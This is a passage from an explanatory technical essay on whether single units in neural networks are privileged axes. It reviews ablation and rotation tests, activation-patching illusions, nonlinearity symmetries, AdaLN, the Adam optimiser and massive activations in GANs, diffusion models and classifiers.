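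Unit 1 of Generator B goes wrong in a different way. The labelling procedure would label it "tree", but ablating it turns a lone tree into half a tree and half a door, and does the same to a lone door. The tree pixels gained in door scenes exactly offset those lost elsewhere, so a researcher who counted tree pixels over all pictures would see no effect.

A test of whether the unit axes are special must also compare ablating units with ablating the same number of rotated directions. For 20 units, the comparison is 20 directions at right angles to one another. In Generator A, ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2 removes 75 percent of both trees and doors, so ablating the tree unit works much better. But in Generator B, ablating the rotated direction works better.

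Random directions are a weak comparison in a real layer. In a space of 512 dimensions, 20 random directions capture on average only 4 percent (20/512) of the squared length of any given direction. They will nearly always miss the directions that represent trees, and so will 20 random units. A fair comparison would rotate all 512 axes and then search the new axes for a tree set as thoroughly as Bau and colleagues searched the old ones. Their artifact experiment used random units as its control, so it shows that the 20 chosen units differ from other units, but not that unit axes are better than other axes.

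### When an intervention opens a dormant pathway

Directions bring a problem of their own. A direction can pass a causal test by combining a part that merely correlates with a concept and a part that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this in language models. They used activation patching, which replaces the value along a direction with its value from another input instead of setting it to zero. If r′ is the activation vector for the other input,

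r becomes r + (v·r′ − v·r)v.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Unit 1 follows the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the signal from input to output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out unit 3. Patching along v from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the difference in unit 1 also activates unit 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Ablating v changes the hidden units from (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. From the outputs alone, v looks like the network's variable for x in both tests.

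Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They wanted to locate the information about which name came first. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that carried it, both in an MLP layer (a block of hidden units inside the model) and in the residual stream (the running total to which all layers add their results).

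The table shows what share of the model's usual preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Place | Patching everything there | Patching the direction found | Without the part that the output weights ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the preference, which is odd because patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. The same check made little difference in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend the check for any direction found this way, along with comparing how much normal activations vary along the direction's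 two parts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for what they consider ordinary facts about representations that run across several units. They also argue that the check rejects good explanations, including unit 3 of the three-unit network. That unit splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patch along only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

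That number depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, we get the full 5. But we also get 5 from the remainder of the suspicious direction v, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once we remove everything that doesn't affect the output. The toy network is so small that the check can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

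Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They often see rates around 85 percent in their own work and regard this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one part can matter a great deal without changing the answer by itself.

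The dispute also depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues concede that their distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer can make v one of the axes. Its value is then x/√2 and its output weight is √2, so it contributes x to the output. The other two axes can be (−1, 1, 1)/√3, where the activity is always zero, and (1, −1, 2)/√6, which has an output weight of zero. The whole signal then passes through v. Calling v illusory therefore assumes that the original three units were the right parts. Makelov and colleagues have a better argument for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components of the model.

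Inserting a door in a GAN's image carries a related risk, because it can combine high values in the door units with surroundings in which those units are normally inactive. The later layers may then respond in a way they seldom do otherwise. A careful experimenter would also check that the altered activation vectors resemble ones the generator produces without intervention.

### Single neurons in diffusion models

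In diffusion models, researchers have mostly intervened in the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. They don't all use "neuron" to mean a unit, which is a value that changes with every picture. In *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a "concept neuron" is one trained weight in an attention layer. Setting a cluster of these weights to zero makes a particular subject appear, such as the cat in a few photographs supplied by the user, whereas ablating units in a GAN makes an object disappear. Liu and colleagues chose the weights because reducing them helped the model reproduce the subject, so the result doesn't show whether the model's units stand for concepts.

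In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) switched off units in Stable Diffusion. They studied prompts for which the model reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. For each prompt, they ablated neurons whose activity was far outside its usual range, then reactivated them, first by layer and then one at a time, to see which ones had to stay off to prevent the copying. Ablating a single neuron or a handful was often enough, while ablating random neurons had no noticeable effect.

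Each of these neurons relates to one memorised picture, which is much narrower than a concept such as "tree". Hintersdorf and colleagues also describe them as triggering the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (*Finding DoRI*, 2025) later found that the images remained in the model after such ablations and concluded that the memorisation was not local after all.

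A neuron can also respond strongly to a prompt without having much to do with its subject. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a large overlap between the neurons selected for different prompts, which suggests that many of them help to make images in general. Its method therefore uses a varied set of prompts to identify these general neurons before selecting the neurons for a concept. Without that step, ablating the neurons for "dog" could remove dogs simply by degrading the whole image.

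*OrthoEraser* (2026) uses two controls to test neurons linked to sensitive content. Suppressing the selected neurons greatly reduced such content, while suppressing a random set of the same size did not. Amplifying the selected neurons, which corresponds to insertion in a GAN, made the content more likely. These results are good evidence for the causal claim, but random neurons are as weak a comparison for the privilege claim as they were in the artifact experiment.

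In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) report two ablations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that failed in different ways. They picked neurons by how strongly changing them affected the CLIP score for the match between prompt and picture. In one ablation, they set the 23 neurons they found for Van Gogh's style to zero. This removed the style but also harmed unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. Mansi and colleagues think the neurons also held information about other concepts. If so, the neurons resemble unit 2 of Generator B, which removes most of the trees and most of the doors when switched off.

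For dogs, the researchers found 14 neurons, and the model still drew dogs after all 14 were switched off. They conclude that the information about dogs is spread across the network. But the number of neurons found depends partly on the researchers' choices. In another of their tests, the method identified 34, 15 or 7 neurons, depending on where they set the threshold. So these 14 neurons were not necessary for drawing dogs, but a larger set might have been.

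The experiments in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) changed weights instead of activations. Halving the cross-attention weights had almost no effect on pictures of a cat. Rotating each neuron's weights independently, which kept their size but changed their direction, badly damaged the pictures. This damage does not by itself show that the model depends on its unit axes, because independent rotations also change the angles between different neurons' weights. A test of the choice of axes has to rotate them all together, as in Generator B.

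Edits along directions are not automatically cleaner than edits to units, either. *CASL* (2026) describes how strengthening an edit along a direction inside a diffusion model often changes a person's identity, the background or the lighting along with the intended attribute. The damage from the Van Gogh ablation therefore does not, on its own, show that units are the wrong axes. Showing that would require a rotated direction that removes the style equally well and does less harm to the other pictures.

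## Which layers have axes that the network treats as special

The layer's design partly determines whether a rotated direction could serve the same function as a unit. We can study the design's effect without generating images, by looking at the operations before and after the units.

Brown and colleagues describe a two-layer network that computes only weighted sums. Its second set of weights can undo any rotation of the units, or any other invertible matrix applied to them, including ones that stretch the axes or tilt them towards one another. Elhage and colleagues apply this argument to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, and see no reason to analyse their individual units.

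Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument fails with a ReLU because mixing units before it rather than after it can change the result. For example, if two units have the values 1 and −1, adding them first gives 0, which the ReLU leaves at 0. Applying the ReLU first gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

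### The changes of axes that a nonlinearity allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes remain possible. For a function σ that acts on each unit separately, they collect every invertible matrix A for which some matrix B satisfies

σ(Ar) = Bσ(r) for every r.

The intertwiner group of a nonlinearity σ is the collection of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. A layer can apply any such A before the nonlinearity, and the next layer's weights can undo the effect with B⁻¹.

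| Function applied to each unit | Changes of axes it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU | The same as for ReLU |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the units |

Tripling a unit's value or swapping two units has the same effect before a ReLU as after it. Reversing a unit's sign does not, because the ReLU then removes the values it would otherwise keep. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.2 instead of removing them, allows exactly the same changes.

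Godfrey and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. For a ReLU layer, if every allowed change maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then each ray must lie along a unit axis, in either the positive or negative direction. Someone who knew only the layer's symmetries could therefore recover its unit axes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this could justify the common practice of interpreting single units, but only in layers with a suitable nonlinearity.

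Researchers tested the theory on a five-layer network that classifies small photographs with about 87 percent accuracy. They changed one layer's weights so that its values just before the ReLU were either randomly rotated or randomly reordered and rescaled. Then they froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, as long as the original training. The network lost much less accuracy after reordering and rescaling than after rotation.

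The later layers were trained long enough to adapt, so this is good evidence that the ReLU discards different information when the axes change. But the frozen layers were trained with the old axes, so a network trained with the rotated axes from the start might do just as well.

### Generators A and B with a ReLU

Adding a ReLU after the two units of each toy generator shows the same problem. Generator A's units are always 0 or 1, so the ReLU doesn't change them. Generator B has one negative value, for the scene with only a door, and the ReLU sets it to 0.

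| Image | B's units | After the ReLU | Tree | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tree only | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Door only | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tree and door | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 |

The lone door becomes half a tree and half a door. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.2, it becomes 0.4 of a tree and 0.6 of a door.

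Changing the drawing weights can't fix Generator B. When the scene has only a door, only the second unit is active, so that unit's tree weight must be zero to keep trees out of the picture. But the second unit is also the only active one when the scene has both a door and a tree, so the tree would disappear there too. The four activation vectors still differ, so an additional nonlinear layer could recover the right pictures.

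Generator B can also get around the ReLU more simply, by adding 0.71 to its first unit before the ReLU is applied. The unit's four values become 0.71, 1.41, 0 and 0.71. None is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the drawing step can then subtract the 0.71. This is consistent with the theory, which requires B to work for every possible input, whereas a generator only has to handle the activations that occur. A nonlinearity therefore singles out the unit axes strongly only if it often changes the values.

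So a ReLU creates an incentive to use the unit axes but doesn't force the network to use them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether such an incentive affects training, using small networks that compress and reconstruct images. Bird replaced the usual nonlinearity with one that acts along other directions. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the layer's activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it.

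After training, the vectors clustered around the directions along which the new nonlinearity acted, not around the unit axes. Random starting weights produced no such clusters. The layer had no nonlinearity before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights rather than from clipping. This is direct evidence that a nonlinearity can shape what a network learns, though only in very small networks. It shows where the activation vectors lie, but not whether each direction has a meaning that people can name.

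### The axes of two GANs

The Progressive GANs in which Bau and colleagues found object units use a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.2 in every layer except the last. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which introduced these networks, also describes a normalisation step after each main convolution in the generator. If a is the activation vector at one location and N is the number of units, the step computes

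b = a / √((a₁² + … + a_N²)/N + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends only on the length of a, which a rotation preserves. For example, (3, 4) and its rotated version (5, 0) both have a root mean square of 3.54. Rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating, so this step doesn't single out any axes. Nor do the convolutions, which form weighted sums of units, or the steps that enlarge the grid, which treat all units alike. That leaves the leaky ReLU.

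Yet this normalisation step raised the number of units matching a class by 19 percent in Bau and colleagues' comparison. They also compared GANs with and without a change to the second network, which learns to recognise generated images. Giving it statistics about how much the images in a batch vary raised the number of different objects, parts and materials that had a matching unit by more than 40 percent. The generator's design stayed the same, so this increase can't have come from a design that made the generator's axes more special.

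A higher count of nameable units is therefore poor evidence for privileged axes, because better training may raise the count. Bau and colleagues note that it increased as the images became more realistic. Better training may not fully explain the effect of normalisation, though. In the 2017 paper's tests, adding normalisation reduced one measure of the distance between generated and real images from 4.39 to 3.56 for faces, but only from 4.02 to 4.01 for bedrooms.

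StyleGAN, a later GAN known for its realistic faces, shows why we have to consider how a network produces a vector separately from how it uses it. The network draws a random vector z uniformly from a sphere and feeds it into a weighted sum. Rotating a sphere doesn't change it, so z has no special axes. A small network then turns z into another vector, w, which controls the image's style. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, point out that the last step in producing w is a leaky ReLU. The rest of the generator takes in w through affine maps, which are weighted sums plus a constant. Unlike the leaky ReLU, these maps could absorb any change of axes.

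Wulff and Torralba plotted the values of w over many samples and found highly irregular distributions. When they reversed the leaky ReLU by multiplying the negative values by 5, the distributions became close to Gaussian. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) uses the same reversal and then transforms the result into a ball that is the same in all directions, although it notes that the distribution can't be exactly Gaussian. No axis of such a ball stands out, so most of what distinguishes the axes of w seems to come from one leaky ReLU.

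### Scales that change with the input

StyleGAN's affine maps turn w into settings for individual channels, and researchers have also used these settings to edit images. Many networks likewise multiply each unit by its own scale. Whether this singles out the unit axes depends on whether the scales are fixed.

Suppose Generator A doubles its first unit before drawing, which doubles every tree and leaves the doors alone. To produce the same pictures, Generator B has to change its units to

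u₁′ = 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and u₂′ = 0.5u₁ + 1.5u₂.

Scaling B's units one at a time can't do this, because each new value depends on both old ones. Doubling only its first unit would turn one tree and no doors into 1.5 trees and −0.5 doors. But if Generator A always doubles its first unit, Generator B's drawing weights can include the two formulas, and B needs no separate scaling step. If A doubles the unit for some prompts and not for others, no fixed weights in B can match both cases.

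Let r be the vector of unit values, D a matrix that scales each unit separately, and R a rotation. If the next weights W normally receive Dr, a network with rotated units Rr can produce the same output by replacing W with WDR⁻¹. When D depends on the prompt, so does WDR⁻¹, but stored weights can't change with every prompt. Two units can still mix freely if the ratio of their scales stays constant.

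Diffusion transformers rely heavily on changing scales. These are diffusion models made of the same kind of blocks as language models, and they include Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. Each block adds its result to a running total z, which passes through the whole network. A step called adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN, controls each block. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, write its first part as

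ẑ = (1 + γ) ⊙ LayerNorm(z) + β.

The block then multiplies its result by a third set of numbers, α, and adds the product to z. A small network uses the denoising step and the prompt to compute a γ, β and α for each unit.

The scales γ and α single out the unit axes because they multiply the units one by one and change during generation. The shift β doesn't, because the weights that compute it could equally well compute a rotated shift. Elhage and colleagues give the running total in a transformer language model as an example of a layer without a privileged basis, but in a diffusion transformer, AdaLN gives the running total special axes.

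Engineers encounter this difference when they compress models. Storing activations as 4-bit numbers works badly if a few channels are much larger than the rest, and rotating the axes can spread the large values out. In language models, engineers can often build the rotation into the stored weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. *KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) explains that AdaLN prevents this in diffusion transformers, so the rotation has to run at every linear layer in every denoising step. *PTQ4ARVG* (2026) reports the same obstacle in two other image generators that use AdaLN. One rotation method cut generation speed to 0.70 times the original and used an extra 159 MB of memory.

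Bouquet and colleagues also checked six kinds of normalisation numerically. They rotated random vectors of 64 numbers, normalised them, rotated them back and compared the results with those from normalising the original vectors directly.

| Normalisation | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.92 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.3 |
| Group normalisation | 2.1 |
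| AdaLN | 4.2 |
| RMSNorm with adaptive scales | 4.4 |

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, like the step in Progressive GANs, and the tiny difference is rounding error. The other methods fail the test, but not all of them single out the unit axes. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of all the units, which singles out only the direction with equal weights on every unit. Any rotation that leaves this direction in place gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the layer. The subtraction is also linear, so it can be built into the preceding weights. This may be why *PTQ4ARVG* includes ordinary layer normalisation among the steps that let a rotation be absorbed into the weights.

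U-Nets, the convolutional networks in older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, use group normalisation, which divides the units into groups, subtracts each group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A rotation that mixes units from different groups changes these statistics, but a rotation within one group gives the same result before or after normalisation if it preserves the average. Before any learned scales are applied, group normalisation therefore singles out groups and not individual units. The network usually then applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which does single out the unit axes.

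A different design could make planes special instead of axes. *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) proposes replacing AdaLN's scales and shifts with rotations. The network groups units into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the condition, such as the kind of object to draw. Two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order, so we could rotate the axes within each pair without affecting this step. If nothing else in the layer treated individual units as special, it would make no sense to ask what one unit of a pair stands for.

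### Axes that come from the optimiser

An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares different locations or words, computes two vectors called a query and a key and uses only their dot product. Rotating both vectors in the same way leaves the dot product unchanged, so the head's design has no preferred axes for queries and keys as long as no step acts on single units. Training can still make some axes special.

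The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, may still have special axes. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam, a common alternative, divides the change in each weight by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. Suppose the error falls fastest in the direction (3, 4). Gradient descent moves in that direction, which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate the axes so that the direction (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along it, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Rotating the axes therefore changes Adam's step but not gradient descent's.

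In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) demonstrated this in small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. Singh trained the networks in pairs, on the same data in the same order. Both networks in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys. To measure the effect of rounding errors, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷.

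With Adam, the rotated pairs diverged four orders of magnitude more at the first step than the slightly perturbed pairs did. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the dot products differed by 56 percent, so the networks had learned different comparisons, not just rotated versions of the same ones. With gradient descent, and with a version of Adam that uses one shared step size for all weights, the difference stayed at the level of rounding error.

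The Progressive GAN researchers trained their networks with Adam, so both the leaky ReLU and the optimiser singled out axes. How much the optimiser contributed is uncertain. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performed worse in every setting after random rotations of the entire parameter space, though it was less sensitive to rotation in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. This suggests that the effect may also be modest in convolutional generators. But even small rotations can matter in simple problems. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) found that when a dataset was rotated by almost any small angle, Adam's linear classifier ended up further from the ideal boundary than gradient descent's.

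These experiments show that Adam's solution depends on the axes, but they don't test whether concepts line up with those axes. Two networks can reach different solutions and both still spread every concept over many units.

### Very large channels in diffusion transformers

Some of the clearest evidence of special axes in trained image generators comes from channels with extremely large values, known as massive activations. Gan and colleagues looked for values about 100 times the median size in a layer. They found them in one channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (676) and two channels of Flux (154 and 1446). These channels had large values at every location and for every image. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a U-Net, had no such channels.

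Channel 676 had an average value of −44.51, compared with a typical size of 0.21 for a channel in the middle of the ranking. If the network had no preferred axes, so large a component would be unlikely to lie along a single unit. In a layer of 2,000 units, a random rotation would spread a value of 44.5 across all of them, with a typical size of about 1 each. The large channels also coincided with peaks in α, the factor by which AdaLN multiplies each block's output. This fits the argument that AdaLN makes the unit axes special, but it doesn't prove that AdaLN causes the large values.

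Researchers disagree about what these channels do. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, argue that the channels carry much of an image's meaning. In five models, including versions of Flux and the text-to-image model Qwen-Image, they ranked each layer's channels by the size of their average value. They set either the top or the bottom channels to zero in every layer at every denoising step. Zeroing the top channels badly damaged the images and their match to the prompt, while zeroing the same number of bottom channels had little effect.

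This is strong evidence that the large channels matter but weaker evidence that they carry meaning. If a channel's value is normally near −44 everywhere, setting it to zero removes a large constant that later steps depend on, whatever else the channel contains. Replacing each value with the channel's average would be a better test, because it would remove only the differences between locations.

Turri and colleagues have more specific evidence from Flux.2-klein. They sorted each image's locations into two clusters using only the values of 12 channels, treated one cluster as the main subject, and compared its outline with that of a segmentation network over 1,600 prompts. The mean intersection over union (IoU) was about 0.5 for the 12 largest channels, about 0.2 for the 12 smallest, and in between for random channels.

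The large channels therefore contain information about where the subject is. However, the clustering method uses only distances between activation vectors, and rotating the 12 channels among themselves doesn't change those distances. We would get the same two clusters from any rotated set of axes. The result supports choosing this 12-dimensional space over spaces made from smaller channels, but it doesn't show that each axis has its own meaning.

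The opposing view is that the large channels mostly add local detail. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, found that disrupting these channels damaged textures and small parts of objects but left the objects and layout largely intact. Disrupting the same number of other channels had much less effect. Across 1,000 prompts, the size of the large channels depended mainly on the denoising step and hardly at all on the text.

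Turri and colleagues' best reply is an experiment in which they copied the large channels from one image's generation into another's. The resulting image moved towards the first image's prompt while keeping much of the second image. However, they copied channels from both the part of the model that processes the prompt and the part that processes the image, so some of the shift may have come directly from the text.

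The two groups may also be studying partly different sets of channels. By the 2025 criterion, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has one massive channel, whose value varies by only 0.50 around its average of −44.51. The model's tenth-largest channel averages −0.18 but varies by 2.36. A set of 12 channels can therefore include one or two huge, nearly constant channels along with others that change a great deal across the picture and could outline its subject. The interventions also differ in strength, since Turri and colleagues removed channels throughout the network, while the image-improvement method in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* suppresses them in a single block.

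On either view, an axis can be special to a network without having a meaning people would name. Channel 676 stands out far more than any sofa unit in a GAN, but GAN Dissection's program would be unlikely to find a label for it, because the channel has almost the same value on a sofa as on the wall behind it.

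## Rotating the units to see whether their meanings survive

A network can have special axes that nobody can name, as channel 676 shows. Conversely, units may have good names even though most other directions in the layer would have equally good ones. To test for this, researchers rotate the axes, name the rotated axes by the same method and check whether they find as many clear meanings. They have compared units with other directions in image classifiers since 2013, and the early results contradicted each other.

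### Random directions that look meaningful

People often describe a unit by the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the activation vector for image x, the images that most activate unit i are those with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images with the largest φ(x)·v. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an influential early classifier of photographs.

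In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. In the digit network, one unit responded to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction responded to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual units, holds most of the meaning.

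Szegedy and colleagues used rows of images as evidence and judged them by eye, without a score. Choosing the images with the strongest responses also makes coherence easy to find, because images at the far end of any direction often have similar activation vectors, and a trained classifier tends to give similar vectors to similar images. Szegedy and colleagues note that inspecting images this way doesn't explain how the network behaves on other images.

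### The two hypotheses of Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues treated the 2013 result as the default assumption and tested it with scored names. They set out two hypotheses:

1. Most directions in a layer match some concept, so units do too, and the unit axes are nothing special.
2. Directions that match a concept are unusual, and units match concepts because training settles on a basis that lines the two up.

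If the first hypothesis is right, rotating the axes should change which concepts have a match but not how many. If the second is right, fewer concepts should have a match after the rotation.

The researchers used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. They counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit with an IoU, or overlap score, above 0.04. Ten units that matched "dog" would therefore count as one concept.

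They drew a random rotation Q by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure. This procedure takes each vector in the matrix in turn, subtracts its components along the earlier ones and rescales the remainder to length 1. Multiplying an activation vector r by Q gives its coordinates on the new axes. Each new axis mixes all 256 units with weights of typical size 1/√256, or 1/16, so it lies at about 86 degrees to a typical unit axis.

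The rotated axes matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the units did. This contradicts the first hypothesis, at least for that layer.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α with α between 0 and 1. Any rotation is a combination of turns in separate planes, and Q^α turns each plane through a fraction α of its full angle. The axes are the units themselves at α = 0 and are fully rotated at α = 1. The number of matches decreased as α increased.

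The rotation doesn't affect what the network can do. If the later layers compute g(r), a network that receives Qr can first apply Qᵀ, which undoes Q, and so compute g(QᵀQr) = g(r). It assigns every image to the same class as before, so the drop can't come from lost information.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of matches fell in both, but it fell further in the scene network, which started with more.

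Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to use rotated activations without the rotation first being undone. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original axes and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. This result is compatible with the retraining experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, in which a rotated network lost much of its accuracy, because they rotated the values just before a ReLU. Zhou and colleagues rotated them after the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can absorb the change.

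The longer paper also suggests why the 2013 researchers saw no difference. For several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit with the best rotated axis. The unit usually had better top images and a higher IoU. But for heads, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that it was the worse match.

### Networks without the final ReLU

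Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test in 2022 on three networks trained to classify photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block of layers. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without those ReLUs. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no nonlinearity at that point.

| Network | Units that match a concept as the axes rotate |
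|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fall |
| ResNet-50 without the ReLU on block outputs | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | Rise |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful comparison because it differs from the standard one in only one way. The result suggests that units line up with concepts in the standard network because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. But both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units even before rotation, so there were fewer matches for rotation to remove. That could explain why the count stayed flat in the modified ResNet-50, but not why it rose in ConvNeXt, where the unit axes matched concepts worse than random axes did.

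The second hypothesis therefore seems right for some layers and wrong for others. Training details also affect the number of matches. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet greatly reduced it, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 percent instead of about 50). They suspect that batch normalisation helps the network rotate its axes during training. In Progressive GANs, a different normalisation step increased the number of matching units.

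### What a drop in matches shows

An 80 percent drop is good evidence that a layer's units are unusual directions. It is much weaker evidence of how closely concepts line up with those units, because a random rotation would ruin almost any set of sparse detectors.

Suppose each of 256 units matches one concept perfectly, with a value of 1 at a random 2 percent of locations and 0 elsewhere. After a random rotation, the presence of a concept typically changes the value on a new axis by 1/16, or about 0.06. Together, the units give that value a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. The concept's effect is less than half the standard deviation, so no threshold on that axis detects the concept well.

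If each concept's direction were 20 degrees away from its unit, the unit would still receive cos 20° = 0.94 of the concept's signal, with noise of only about 0.05 from the other concepts, so it would remain an excellent detector. A random rotation would again destroy nearly all the matches. Because the drop would be about the same as when the directions and units align exactly, it can't show whether the units are the concept directions or are only near them.

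The result also depends on the list of concepts. A rotated axis counts only if it matches one of the 1,197 classes in the labelled images, mostly things with ordinary names, such as objects, materials and colours. An axis that consistently responds to "a tree without a door" does not count. The drop therefore shows that units fit this vocabulary better than random axes do. A method that writes free-text descriptions might find a smaller gap.

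### Rotations that do better than the units

Random axes are a weak comparison for the units. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for a rotation that would be more interpretable than the units. They reasoned that an image patch that shows a car doesn't also show a plane or the sky, so on good axes only a few detectors should be active at any one location.

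They started from the unit axes and adjusted them gradually, without using any concept labels and keeping the axes at right angles. For an axis wᵢ, the detector's output at a location with activation vector r is

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·r − bᵢ)/Mᵢ).

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the detector's threshold, and Mᵢ controls how sharply it switches from off to on. Training favoured axes that left few detectors on at each location, with at least one clearly on. It also penalised detectors that were almost never on and encouraged a wide margin between on and off.

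The researchers then named the learned axes with the Network Dissection classes and computed two scores. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the number of matches at every IoU cut-off. The score for total detectors equals the sum of all their IoUs, and the score for distinct concepts equals the sum of the best IoU for each concept.

In a ResNet18, the learned axes scored higher than the units on both measures. In a VGG16, another standard classifier, they scored clearly higher on the total but only tied on distinct concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues also report improvements for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. But when they trained without the penalty for inactive detectors, the learned axes scored far below the units on the total in both networks they tested this way.

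The two sets of axes also had different thresholds. Each unit's threshold marked its top 0.5 percent of activations, while the learned axes used thresholds fitted during training. If a concept covers 10 percent of the locations, a mask covering 0.5 percent can't have an IoU above 0.05, however good the axis is. So some of the improvement may come from better thresholds rather than better directions.

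The same paper compared both bases with 660 directions that a supervised method had learned from labels, one for each object or part. These directions did much better than the learned rotation on distinct concepts. They don't form a set of perpendicular axes, and no rotation could include them all because the layers had only 512 units. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, with an average of 86 degrees in the ResNet18 and 88 in the VGG16, but the closest pair in the ResNet18 was only 45.5 degrees apart.

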